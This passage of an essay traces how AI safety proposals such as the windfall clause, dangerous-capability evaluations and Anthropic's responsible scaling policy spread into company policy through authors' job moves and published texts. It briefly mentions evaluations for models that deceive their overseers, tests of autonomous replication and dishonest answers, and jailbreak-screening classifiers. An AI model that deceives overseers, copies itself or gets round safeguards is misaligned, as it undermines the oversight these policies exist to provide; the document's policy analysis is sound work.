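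They defined a windfall as annual profits above a substantial fraction of world output, for instance 1%. World output is now above $100 trillion a year, so at that level a company would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit. For comparison, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. A company's payments would depend on its profits as a share of world output, with small sums due as it approached the threshold. The company would sign the contract with a separate distributor, which would receive the money.

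The report argued that American company law allows directors to sign such a promise even though they must act in the company's interests. A windfall is so unlikely that the promise has a low expected cost, and it could immediately improve the company's standing with employees, customers and governments.

At least three of the six authors went to frontier developers. O'Keefe already listed an OpenAI email address in the report, Leung later joined OpenAI, and Dafoe joined DeepMind. OpenAI had helped pay for the work, and Miles Brundage, then on its policy staff, commented on a draft. OpenAI still did not sign, which suggests that a sympathetic company and a few well-placed authors were not enough.

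OpenAI had less reason to sign than it might seem, because it already had an arrangement that served much of the same purpose. In 2019, before the report came out, it had set up a company in which investors could earn only a capped return. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, OpenAI's nonprofit had a right to all profits above the cap. OpenAI gave up this arrangement in its October 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit now holds a large stake in the company instead.

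The closest recent parallel is at Anthropic. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is committing 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Like the Oxford researchers, Anthropic gives disruption to workers as an example of a problem the money might address.

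| | Windfall clause | OpenAI's profit cap | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the transfer | Annual profits around 1% of world output, with small sums before that | Investors reaching the cap on their returns | 5% of shares at the start, then growth in the company's value |
| Who receives it | A separate distributor | OpenAI's own nonprofit | A fund that Anthropic wholly owns |
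| What holds the company to it | A contract with the distributor | The company's structure, until 2025 | The initial commitment; later additions are at the board's discretion |

Anthropic's fund shares the windfall clause's general aim and has a rule that makes the contribution grow with the company's success, but it lacks the contract with an outsider that made the original proposal more than a statement of good intentions. The similarity doesn't show where Anthropic got the idea, because the company's existing giving could have led it to create such a fund on its own. Its founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees donate. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that these pledges and the fund together cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares.

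The windfall clause did not become policy in the form its authors proposed. The developer that has recently come closest to it is not one of the two that hired O'Keefe, Leung and Dafoe, which counts against the idea that proposals spread when their authors join companies. It is only weak evidence that proposals spread through published reports, because nobody has shown that the people who designed the fund had the report in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues did say they hoped to stimulate similar proposals, and they may have succeeded in that, though almost any author could claim success by such a loose standard.

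Safety staff can start testing models on their own authority, but they cannot commit the company to giving away future profits. Neither O'Keefe nor Leung held a position with the authority to do so.

### Evaluations for extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Shevlane and twenty co-authors published in May 2023, proposed that developers evaluate whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use them to cause harm. Developers should then use the results when deciding whether to continue training, whether to release the model, how to secure it and what to tell outsiders.

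Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their first policies, which relied on tests of dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses regular evaluations to detect early when a model is approaching one. The company adopted the two parts of the proposal at different times. The first version of the framework mostly covered what models can do, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers.

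Shevlane and Dafoe already worked at Google DeepMind when the paper appeared, so they were not outsiders who won over a company with their writing. Its other authors included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, Christiano, and several researchers from outside institutes. Leung, who by then worked at OpenAI, was also an author. Staff at three of the companies that were meant to adopt the proposal had therefore helped to write it.

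This could be evidence that the idea spread through people, since staff inside the companies both wrote it down and were there to put it into effect. Or the paper may only have recorded what safety staff at several companies already agreed on, in which case neither the text nor anybody's move had much effect. For the three early adopters, the second explanation seems to me at least as likely as the first. The paper might have mattered more at companies that had no author on the list, because it described what their competitors considered reasonable.

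Dafoe and Leung also worked on the windfall clause, which did not become policy at their two employers, although this proposal did. Their presence cannot explain the difference. The content of the proposals might, and so might the number of other people at each company who already wanted them adopted.

### An adviser at xAI and a welfare researcher at Anthropic

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has advised Elon Musk's company xAI since its launch in July 2023. His centre helped develop WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and MASK, a test of whether a model will state things that it has represented internally as false. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 uses both tests and requires the model to answer dishonestly less than half the time on MASK.

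This case has the most specific match between an adviser's work and a company's policy. Hendrycks had also written about catastrophic risks from AI well before xAI existed, so for his general concerns, though not for the two tests, the writing came first, then the move, then the policy. But xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a policy and would have needed some tests to put in it, and both of these were public and free to use. Hendrycks's role probably affected which tests xAI chose, but there is much less reason to think it affected whether xAI had a policy at all. A limit of one dishonest answer in two is also so lax that it is hard to see it as a victory for a safety advocate.

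Kyle Fish is a useful comparison because AI welfare had no place in company policy when he started. He co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a late 2024 report arguing that some AI systems might soon have interests that matter morally, and that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Anthropic hired him shortly before the report came out. The company announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and in August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

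An employee dedicated to the subject very likely made these steps faster and more concrete. But a company creates such a post only if somebody there already takes the question seriously, which is a clear selection effect. Also, the changes were to Anthropic's research and products, not to its frontier safety policy, which deals with severe risks to people.

### Authors who stayed outside

Some authors did not take jobs at the companies that adopted their ideas. The main example is METR, which Anthropic credited with the idea of an RSP and most of whose staff stayed there. Fish's principal co-authors, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, also stayed outside Anthropic, as did several of the researchers who signed the paper on extreme risks.

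In an older case, people who held no post at Anthropic helped design its trust, which affects how the company's directors are chosen. Anthropic wrote an early version into its investment documents in 2021, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". It then spent two years reworking the legal structure with help from John Morley of Yale Law School, Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of the advisory firm Ethical Compass, and lawyers at Wilson Sonsini.

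These careers show that a permanent move to a company is unnecessary, but not that a text alone is enough. METR's staff helped with the drafting, the lawyers gave direct advice, and Long, Sebo and the outside contributors to the extreme-risks paper all had a co-author inside a company. Clear evidence that a text can be enough would be a company adopting a distinctive proposal from someone it had never met. The table contains no such case, but it would be rash to conclude that such cases are rare, given how the names were chosen.

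### Who is missing from the list

Nearly everyone in the table is there because they are known to have both written a proposal and joined or advised a company. Companies announce new directors, but people who read a proposal and use it don't announce that. A search that starts with announcements will find personal contact in every case, because contact was the condition for inclusion.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people each publish a safety proposal. Companies hire 40 of them and adopt 10 of their proposals, or 25%. Companies also adopt 40 of the 160 proposals from people who stay outside, again 25%, so hiring makes no difference. Someone who collects cases of well-known authors who moved and saw their ideas adopted will find the 10 and may conclude that moving works. The 40 successes from outside are easier to miss because there is no job announcement to draw attention to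 them. The list will also leave out most of the 30 authors who moved but whose proposals were not adopted.

The windfall clause is in the table only because its authors became prominent for other reasons. Other proposals must have failed after AI companies hired their authors, and many more must have failed without any of their authors being hired. Without those cases, it is impossible to calculate either group's success rate or compare the two.

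The cases also come from a small group of friends and colleagues, and they overlap too much to count as separate observations. Dafoe and Christiano each appear twice, and Christiano and Karnofsky worked on the same idea for the same company.

A fairer study would start with every proposal published in a given year, whether or not companies later adopted it. It would record each author's jobs and other contacts with companies before looking at the policies. Even a study of perhaps fifty proposals from 2023 would be more useful than another dozen career histories of people already famous in the field.

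## The responsible scaling policy, from outside proposal to its 2026 revision

The responsible scaling policy (RSP) is better documented than most safety proposals. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes, METR has published the general proposal, and Karnofsky, who worked on both, has explained at length why he wanted the policy rewritten. Readers can therefore compare the idea before and after one of its developers joined the company that had adopted it.

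### Who contributed what in 2023

Anthropic said in the first version of its policy, dated 19 September 2023, that it had followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", along with government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for "substantial advice and collaboration", and in its announcement it credited the nonprofit with originating the framework.

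ARC Evals, now METR, published its explanation on 26 September. In the post, it credited Christiano with much of the idea's content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, now METR's director of policy, for help with framing and language. It had been consulting "several parties" about such policies, and it listed Anthropic's announcement among the existing discussions of them.

Anthropic's staff therefore learned about the proposal while in contact with the people working on it, which supports the view that it spread through personal ties. But Christiano and his colleagues had probably written down parts of the framework, and Anthropic's drafters may have learned more from those private drafts than from any meeting. Neither organisation has published the drafts, emails or notes that would settle this.

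Anthropic developed some of its security measures in a similar way, in consultation with researchers whose report on protecting model weights the RAND Corporation had not yet published. Authors choose who sees a private draft, so early access depends on contact with them, even if readers are then persuaded by the text alone.

ARC Evals' clearest contribution was a set of tests for what it called autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new obstacles. It specialised in these tests, which take tacit knowledge to design, and had already worked with Anthropic to run them on a model similar to Claude 2. Under the first policy, a model that succeeded at half of a list of autonomous replication tasks would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic developed this threshold in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and singled out their expertise on it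 in the announcement.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. A checkpoint prompts more testing but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The threshold was the contribution with the clearest personal origin, and it lost much of its force after thirteen months, while the general structure of thresholds and matching safeguards stayed in place until 2026.

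Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomous replication. ARC Evals' post has no such scale. It lists five things a good policy needs: limits on dangerous abilities, protections, evaluations, a response if protections fall behind, and accountability. Anthropic's first policy covers all five but arranges them differently, so Anthropic's staff seem to have understood the idea well and done much of the drafting themselves.

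### A stricter promise than the proposal

When Anthropic adopted ARC Evals' proposal, it made the terms on competitors stricter. ARC Evals had suggested an exception for a developer whose rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's exception was much narrower, covering an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

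Otherwise, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so it could afford to. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

Karnofsky's later account suggests how this could have happened. In 2023 he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would push back on anything unrealistic. He also thought it useful for them to agree on what safety would require, even where he doubted they could manage it in time. The people behind the proposal were therefore relying partly on companies to correct it, but on this point Anthropic went further than they had asked.

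In the online dialogue *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, held before OpenAI published its first policy, one participant distinguished between a document that describes what a company expects to do and one that binds the company to do it. This participant expected companies to avoid making real commitments if they couldn't take them back later. The other participant thought it was mostly good to make policies hard to weaken.

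Both called the undefined higher levels of Anthropic's policy an "IOU", since Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. They put the chance that Anthropic would work out ASL-4 in time at roughly 60%. In March 2025 Anthropic instead dropped its promise to define each level in advance, and in May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A forum post that May was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. According to GovAI, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

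Anthropic had also widened its exception for competitors. GovAI notes that under the second version, from October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This brought the policy closer to what ARC Evals had proposed a year earlier. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic around the same time, but the changelog doesn't list drafters, so it can't show whether he had any part in the change.

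### Karnofsky's route into the company

In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an essay by Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar there, on "if-then commitments", which are promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a capability threshold. These commitments are the core of an RSP, and the essay describes them in a form that any company or government could use. It avoids the name "responsible scaling", which participants in the 2023 dialogue disliked because it implied that a company could scale up responsibly.

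When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it described the original as resting on "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Karnofsky's essay shares this phrase, but that is weak evidence of the essay's influence, because he had been on the staff for a year by then and the 2023 dialogue had already described an RSP as a set of promises about what a company would do "when X happens". The essay's timing is also weak evidence, because Karnofsky published it at around the time he started advising Anthropic and the company issued the second version of its policy.

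Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. A spokesperson confirmed to them that he was working on the RSP and other safety planning as a "member of the technical staff", reporting to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Mathews and Goldman noted that three close family members now held influential roles at the company.

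A safety policy is meant to restrain a company's leaders, among others. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was the brother-in-law of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who helps to propose changes to the policy. His household also had a financial interest in the company's success. Under its current policy, Anthropic treats personal ties as a conflict of interest for the outsiders who review its risk assessments. These reviewers may not live with, be related to or have a romantic relationship with anyone at the company.

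Karnofsky was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, when he helped ARC Evals with framing and language. In 2023, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* reminded readers of the marriage. No published evidence shows that it affected what ARC Evals or Anthropic wrote, but an author with no friends or relatives at Anthropic could not expect the company to give a proposal the same attention.

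### What the written policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's most detailed evidence that the policy had an effect concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make it hard for users to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The company's researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to make its models resist jailbreaks, and Anthropic also credits the policy.

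Deploying the classifiers then took work from much of the company. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers without making those systems too slow or expensive. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decided which customers to exempt, and worked with partners that offer Claude on their own platforms. These people had different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a public goal, only some of them would have treated the work as important, and the defences would have stayed weak.

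Writing about the safeguards also affected the safeguards themselves. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it prepared a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that collecting the information in one place helped the company see where its defences were weakest. Later, when someone suggested changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report thus continued to influence small decisions that outsiders would probably never have noticed.

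The policy's effects on security were more mixed. It led Anthropic to put more effort into protecting model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky suspects this took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required stopping even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025 so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

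This is good evidence that a written policy can change what a company's staff do, although it comes mainly from someone who helped carry the policy out. Anthropic would have had reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists even without an RSP, and nobody can know how far it would have gone. Staff also worked to get the policy followed. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved, and Karnofsky advised teams on what the commitments required. He thinks such policies get most of their effect from having people in the company who take them seriously.

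Anthropic's own policy drove this work. It had the authority of the company's leaders behind it, while an engineer with other deadlines could have ignored ARC Evals' post.

### What version 3.0 changed

Karnofsky began pushing for a new kind of policy in February 2025, a month after he joined the staff. The new policy, version 3.0, took effect a year later, on 24 February 2026. Its most controversial change removed the apparent promise to pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic had described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

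The table uses ARC Evals' five components to compare Anthropic's first policy with the current one, which keeps the structure of version 3.0.

| Component | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Serious misuse risk or early signs of autonomous replication | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research |
| Protections | Safeguards that Anthropic must have in place at ASL-3, with higher levels to follow | ASL-3 safeguards stay; many stronger ones are recommendations for the industry |
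| Evaluation | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of some new models |
| Response | Pause if safeguards are not ready | A promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Accountability | Board approval of changes, a Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports to the board and trust | Similar rules, plus outside review of Risk Reports in some cases |

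If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay development or deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic must also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither requirement applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when competitive pressure would be strongest.

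The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports cover the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic has to give its view of the overall risk in these reports and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

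Some smaller changes also loosened the policy. The old version required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It also turned the protection of model weights against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry. GovAI found that the new policy had also dropped radiological, nuclear and cyber risks without explanation, but stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

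### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Many people took the old policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models to similar effect. Anthropic cited RAND's report on model weights, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

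He also argued that impossible goals motivate people less than difficult ones. The effort to reach ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but he felt that preparing for ASL-4 left the company to choose between long shots that would probably waste a lot of work and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

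If staff had concluded that a model had passed one of the next thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, which would have been a major setback. Most worryingly, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure because of this to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted people to be able to report a high risk without triggering a slowdown or halt that he thought would do little good.

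ARC Evals had hoped that an open admission of danger would lead governments to act. Anthropic's biology tests could show neither safety nor danger, and Karnofsky now thinks this kind of uncertainty may last for a long time. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and its rivals would benefit. He allowed that a pause could make sense in other circumstances, but did not think anyone could specify those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

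He also complained that many readers treated the old policy as a "sacred cow" and any loosening as dishonourable, when he had always thought of it as a first version. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Readers had good reasons for that impression. The first policy contains the words "we commit to pause", in a sentence Anthropic printed in bold. The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the industry. According to its *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West took the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building its tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

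This misunderstanding, if it was one, is some of the best evidence in this case that writing has an influence of its own. Outsiders had only the text, and they held Anthropic to what it appeared to promise, whatever the people behind it had meant. The text also seems to have constrained Karnofsky for a while. He had helped to develop it, had joined the company and had good access to its leaders, but he still needed a year to get the promise changed.

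### The critics and METR

GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more positively. They had three main worries about dropping the pause commitment. Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would no longer break a well-known promise. A report in which Anthropic admitted a high risk and justified going ahead would attract much less attention than a pause. And other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything to them.

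They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. If the real problem is that a company can't be careful unless others are too, they argued, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The new transparency measures also rely heavily on the company to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

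The reviewers accepted the change partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred an open admission of this to a promise that the company would break, or would keep only by arguing that its models added little risk. Their argument is reasonable if the promise was already worthless, but weaker if the possibility of having to pause was making staff work harder on safeguards, as Karnofsky's own account of ASL-3 might suggest. He thinks most of that motivation came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and that embarrassment at missing such a goal will be enough to motivate staff.

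METR's response matters more than most because METR developed the idea and stayed outside Anthropic. Painter reviewed an early draft of version 3.0, so METR still had private access to Anthropic's drafting more than two years after the first policy. He told TIME, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models. He liked the public roadmaps and risk reports, but Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without clear limits justifies one small step after another.

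Engadget presented the change as following a Pentagon pressure campaign against Anthropic. That dispute might have affected the timing or final wording, but it probably did not prompt the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's latest model had outgrown most of the tests of autonomy. The company had therefore based its conclusion that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Removing the penalty for an alarming result may have made Anthropic's assessments more honest, but it did not strengthen the evidence. However, METR could identify this weakness because Anthropic had explained its reasoning.

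### From version 3.1 to the slowdown of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it might pause even where the promises about competitors did not require a pause. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

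Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a Risk Report, but relaxed the rule on internal sharing. Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research, which it admitted had been hard to specify. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

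One early result offers some evidence on whether non-binding goals get work done. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Its deadline was 1 January 2027, and it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that staff would take a realistic public target seriously, but one goal that the company chose and judged itself can't show that the roadmap works as well as the old commitments.

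Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to steer safely. He proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and said Anthropic was voluntarily taking first steps in that direction. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

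The six-week delay partly suits Karnofsky's argument, since the company could act cautiously without a promise that forced it to. But it fits less well with his February claim that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, which was one of his reasons for thinking the old commitment did little good. That prediction may still be right as he worded it, since the delay was short and Amodei called it voluntary. Still, Anthropic evidently didn't regard every unilateral delay as self-defeating.

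The slowdown seems to have depended more on the judgement of the company's leaders than on the text of its RSP. Under other leaders, outsiders would have had little basis in version 3.4 for demanding the same delay. Anthropic may yet write a firmer policy. In its October roadmap, it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

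### Whether an insider improved the idea or changed it

One reading is that Karnofsky brought the idea into Anthropic faithfully and improved it with experience. ARC Evals' post gives this some support. In it, ARC Evals allowed a developer to continue if its rivals were racing ahead, described RSPs as a first step and as practice for later regulation, and warned that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and the post does not require a company to stop regardless of what its competitors do. On this reading, Anthropic's first policy departed from the proposal, and version 3.0 moved back towards it.

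But the post also gave pausing a larger role than his account suggests. One of its five components included being prepared to pause, and the post mentioned the possibility of an indefinite pause if AI could cause human extinction or automate AI research. The post expected a developer that went ahead anyway to admit the danger openly, and Version 3.0 keeps only a milder form of that admission. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers, it has to use its Risk Report to compare itself with its competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Karnofsky has said he would now tone down the original language about immediate danger.

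The other reading is that Karnofsky's position at Anthropic changed his view of what a good policy should contain. By his own account, he learned a lot there. He came to think that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had believed, and that a policy should reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business. He began pushing for the rewrite within months of starting to advise the company. A sceptic can point out that the new view was also much more convenient for his employer.

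His marriage can't explain the change by itself, because he was already married to Anthropic's president when he helped with the stricter proposals of 2023. After that, his access to the company's daily work, the company's value and the political climate all changed. An outsider would have noticed the politics but probably wouldn't have known how much pressure staff felt when deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. That part of his case depends most on his having worked there. But a job at a company provides both inside knowledge and a reason to sympathise with the company, and his testimony doesn't show how much each influenced him.

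A better test is to compare Karnofsky with the other two people METR thanked by name in 2023. Painter stayed at METR, understood the reasons for the rewrite and still feared a gradual slide. Christiano, who had contributed much of the content, still wanted developers to slow down if necessary when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he did not say that one company should do so alone. Neither has campaigned for the change Karnofsky made. The differences between the three are smaller than the argument over a broken promise might suggest, and three people are too few to establish a pattern. But the differences are what one would expect if working at Anthropic had moved Karnofsky somewhat towards the company's view.

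In this case, staff moves appear to have mattered more for the 2026 revision than for the original adoption. Anthropic adopted the idea in 2023, and made it stricter, without employing any of the three. The revision needed someone to argue for it inside the company for a year, using evidence that outsiders did not have. Another employee might have done the same, since Anthropic's leaders also knew that they could not meet the higher standards. But Karnofsky could say that he had helped develop the original idea, which probably made it easier for colleagues to accept that loosening the policy did not betray it.

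## Citations, acknowledgements and shared wording in company policies

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now METR, in its first policy, but the two organisations were so close that the thanks could refer to conversations as easily as to documents. Most other developers had weaker ties to the people behind the proposal. The sources their policies credit and the wording they share with other texts are both evidence of where the ideas came from, but the two often conflict. OpenAI credits METR but writes mostly in its own terms. Microsoft's 2025 policy does not mention METR, although it shares several phrases with a METR sample policy.

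### Whom the companies credit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which came out three months after ARC Evals' post, recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies". It named none of them, but it linked those three words to the post, so somebody at OpenAI knew about it. The choice of link is slightly odd, because ARC Evals had no models of its own and therefore no policy to publish, while Anthropic had both. OpenAI's drafters may have seen the post as the standard account of the idea, or they may have preferred not to link to a competitor.

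OpenAI may have got the idea from talking to ARC Evals staff rather than by reading about it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, so staff at the two organisations had already worked together. They could have discussed the idea months before ARC Evals published anything.

OpenAI cited its rivals more specifically. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it said in one footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated RSP, and in another that Meta's recent framework had partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. These notes are some of the best evidence for the text channel because they connect particular features of one company's policy to another company's published document. No one has reported that either feature depended on somebody changing jobs.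 However, the word "parallels" leaves open whether OpenAI copied the reports or arrived at them separately.

The clearest credit to METR came much later, in a document OpenAI published in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR", and lists the proposal alongside international standards and US government guidance on managing AI risk. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy regulators, so it had a reason to show that its approach has respectable origins. The document's risk levels, including the comparison with the tools of 2021, come largely from OpenAI's own earlier framework.

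G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says on its website that it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In its press release, G42 said the two organisations' insights helped shape its plans for governance and for reducing risk. The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) also connects the framework to a promise G42 made at the Seoul summit the year before. G42 probably wanted a policy because of that promise, and its advisers' input partly explains the policy's content.

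Microsoft gives a similar reason for its policy, saying that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has its "genesis" in the Seoul commitments. The company thanks internal and external experts for advice on which dangers to track, but doesn't name them. It is more specific about security, listing several standards and RAND's report on protecting model weights.

METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers set up, give different accounts of how these policies began. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR published "an initial primer on them". A primer explains something that already exists, so this wording gives METR a smaller role than METR gives itself. OpenAI, a founding member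 of the forum, has since endorsed METR's version.

### METR's five components in three policies

The table shows how three companies with different links to METR dealt with the five components in ARC Evals' post. OpenAI's drafters knew the post, G42 had direct help from METR, and Microsoft has no publicly known link to METR's authors.

| Component | OpenAI, December 2023 | G42, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
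|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Four risk levels in each of four areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion | Thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks | Four risk levels in each of three areas |
| Protections | Extra security for high-risk models; release only at "medium" risk or below | Four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security | Stronger safeguards at each level; release only at "medium" risk or below |
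| Evaluation | Tests before and after adding safeguards, with forecasts of future risks | Quick tests, then in-depth ones if the quick tests can't rule out danger | General benchmarks at least every six months, then deeper tests of models that do well |
| Response | No further development of a model still at "critical" risk after safeguards | Conditions for halting deployment and development | A pause if Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk |
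| Accountability | An internal advisory group, with the board involved | A governance board, internal audits and annual outside reviews | Senior executives decide; internal audit and board oversight |

All three policies have all five components, so a reader could not tell from the table which company METR had helped. If anything, G42 set thresholds for fewer dangers than the other two. Almost any sensible plan for handling a hazard has to specify what would be dangerous, how to detect it, what to do about it and who checks, so finding all five components in a policy is weak evidence that its drafters had read METR's post.

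The table suggests that Microsoft drew on a different source, OpenAI. Microsoft uses four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and scores each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI had used the same labels and the same two rounds of scoring fourteen months earlier. At both companies, the critical level covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous" new threat. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its staff could have learned about the scheme from people there, but they could also have read it online.

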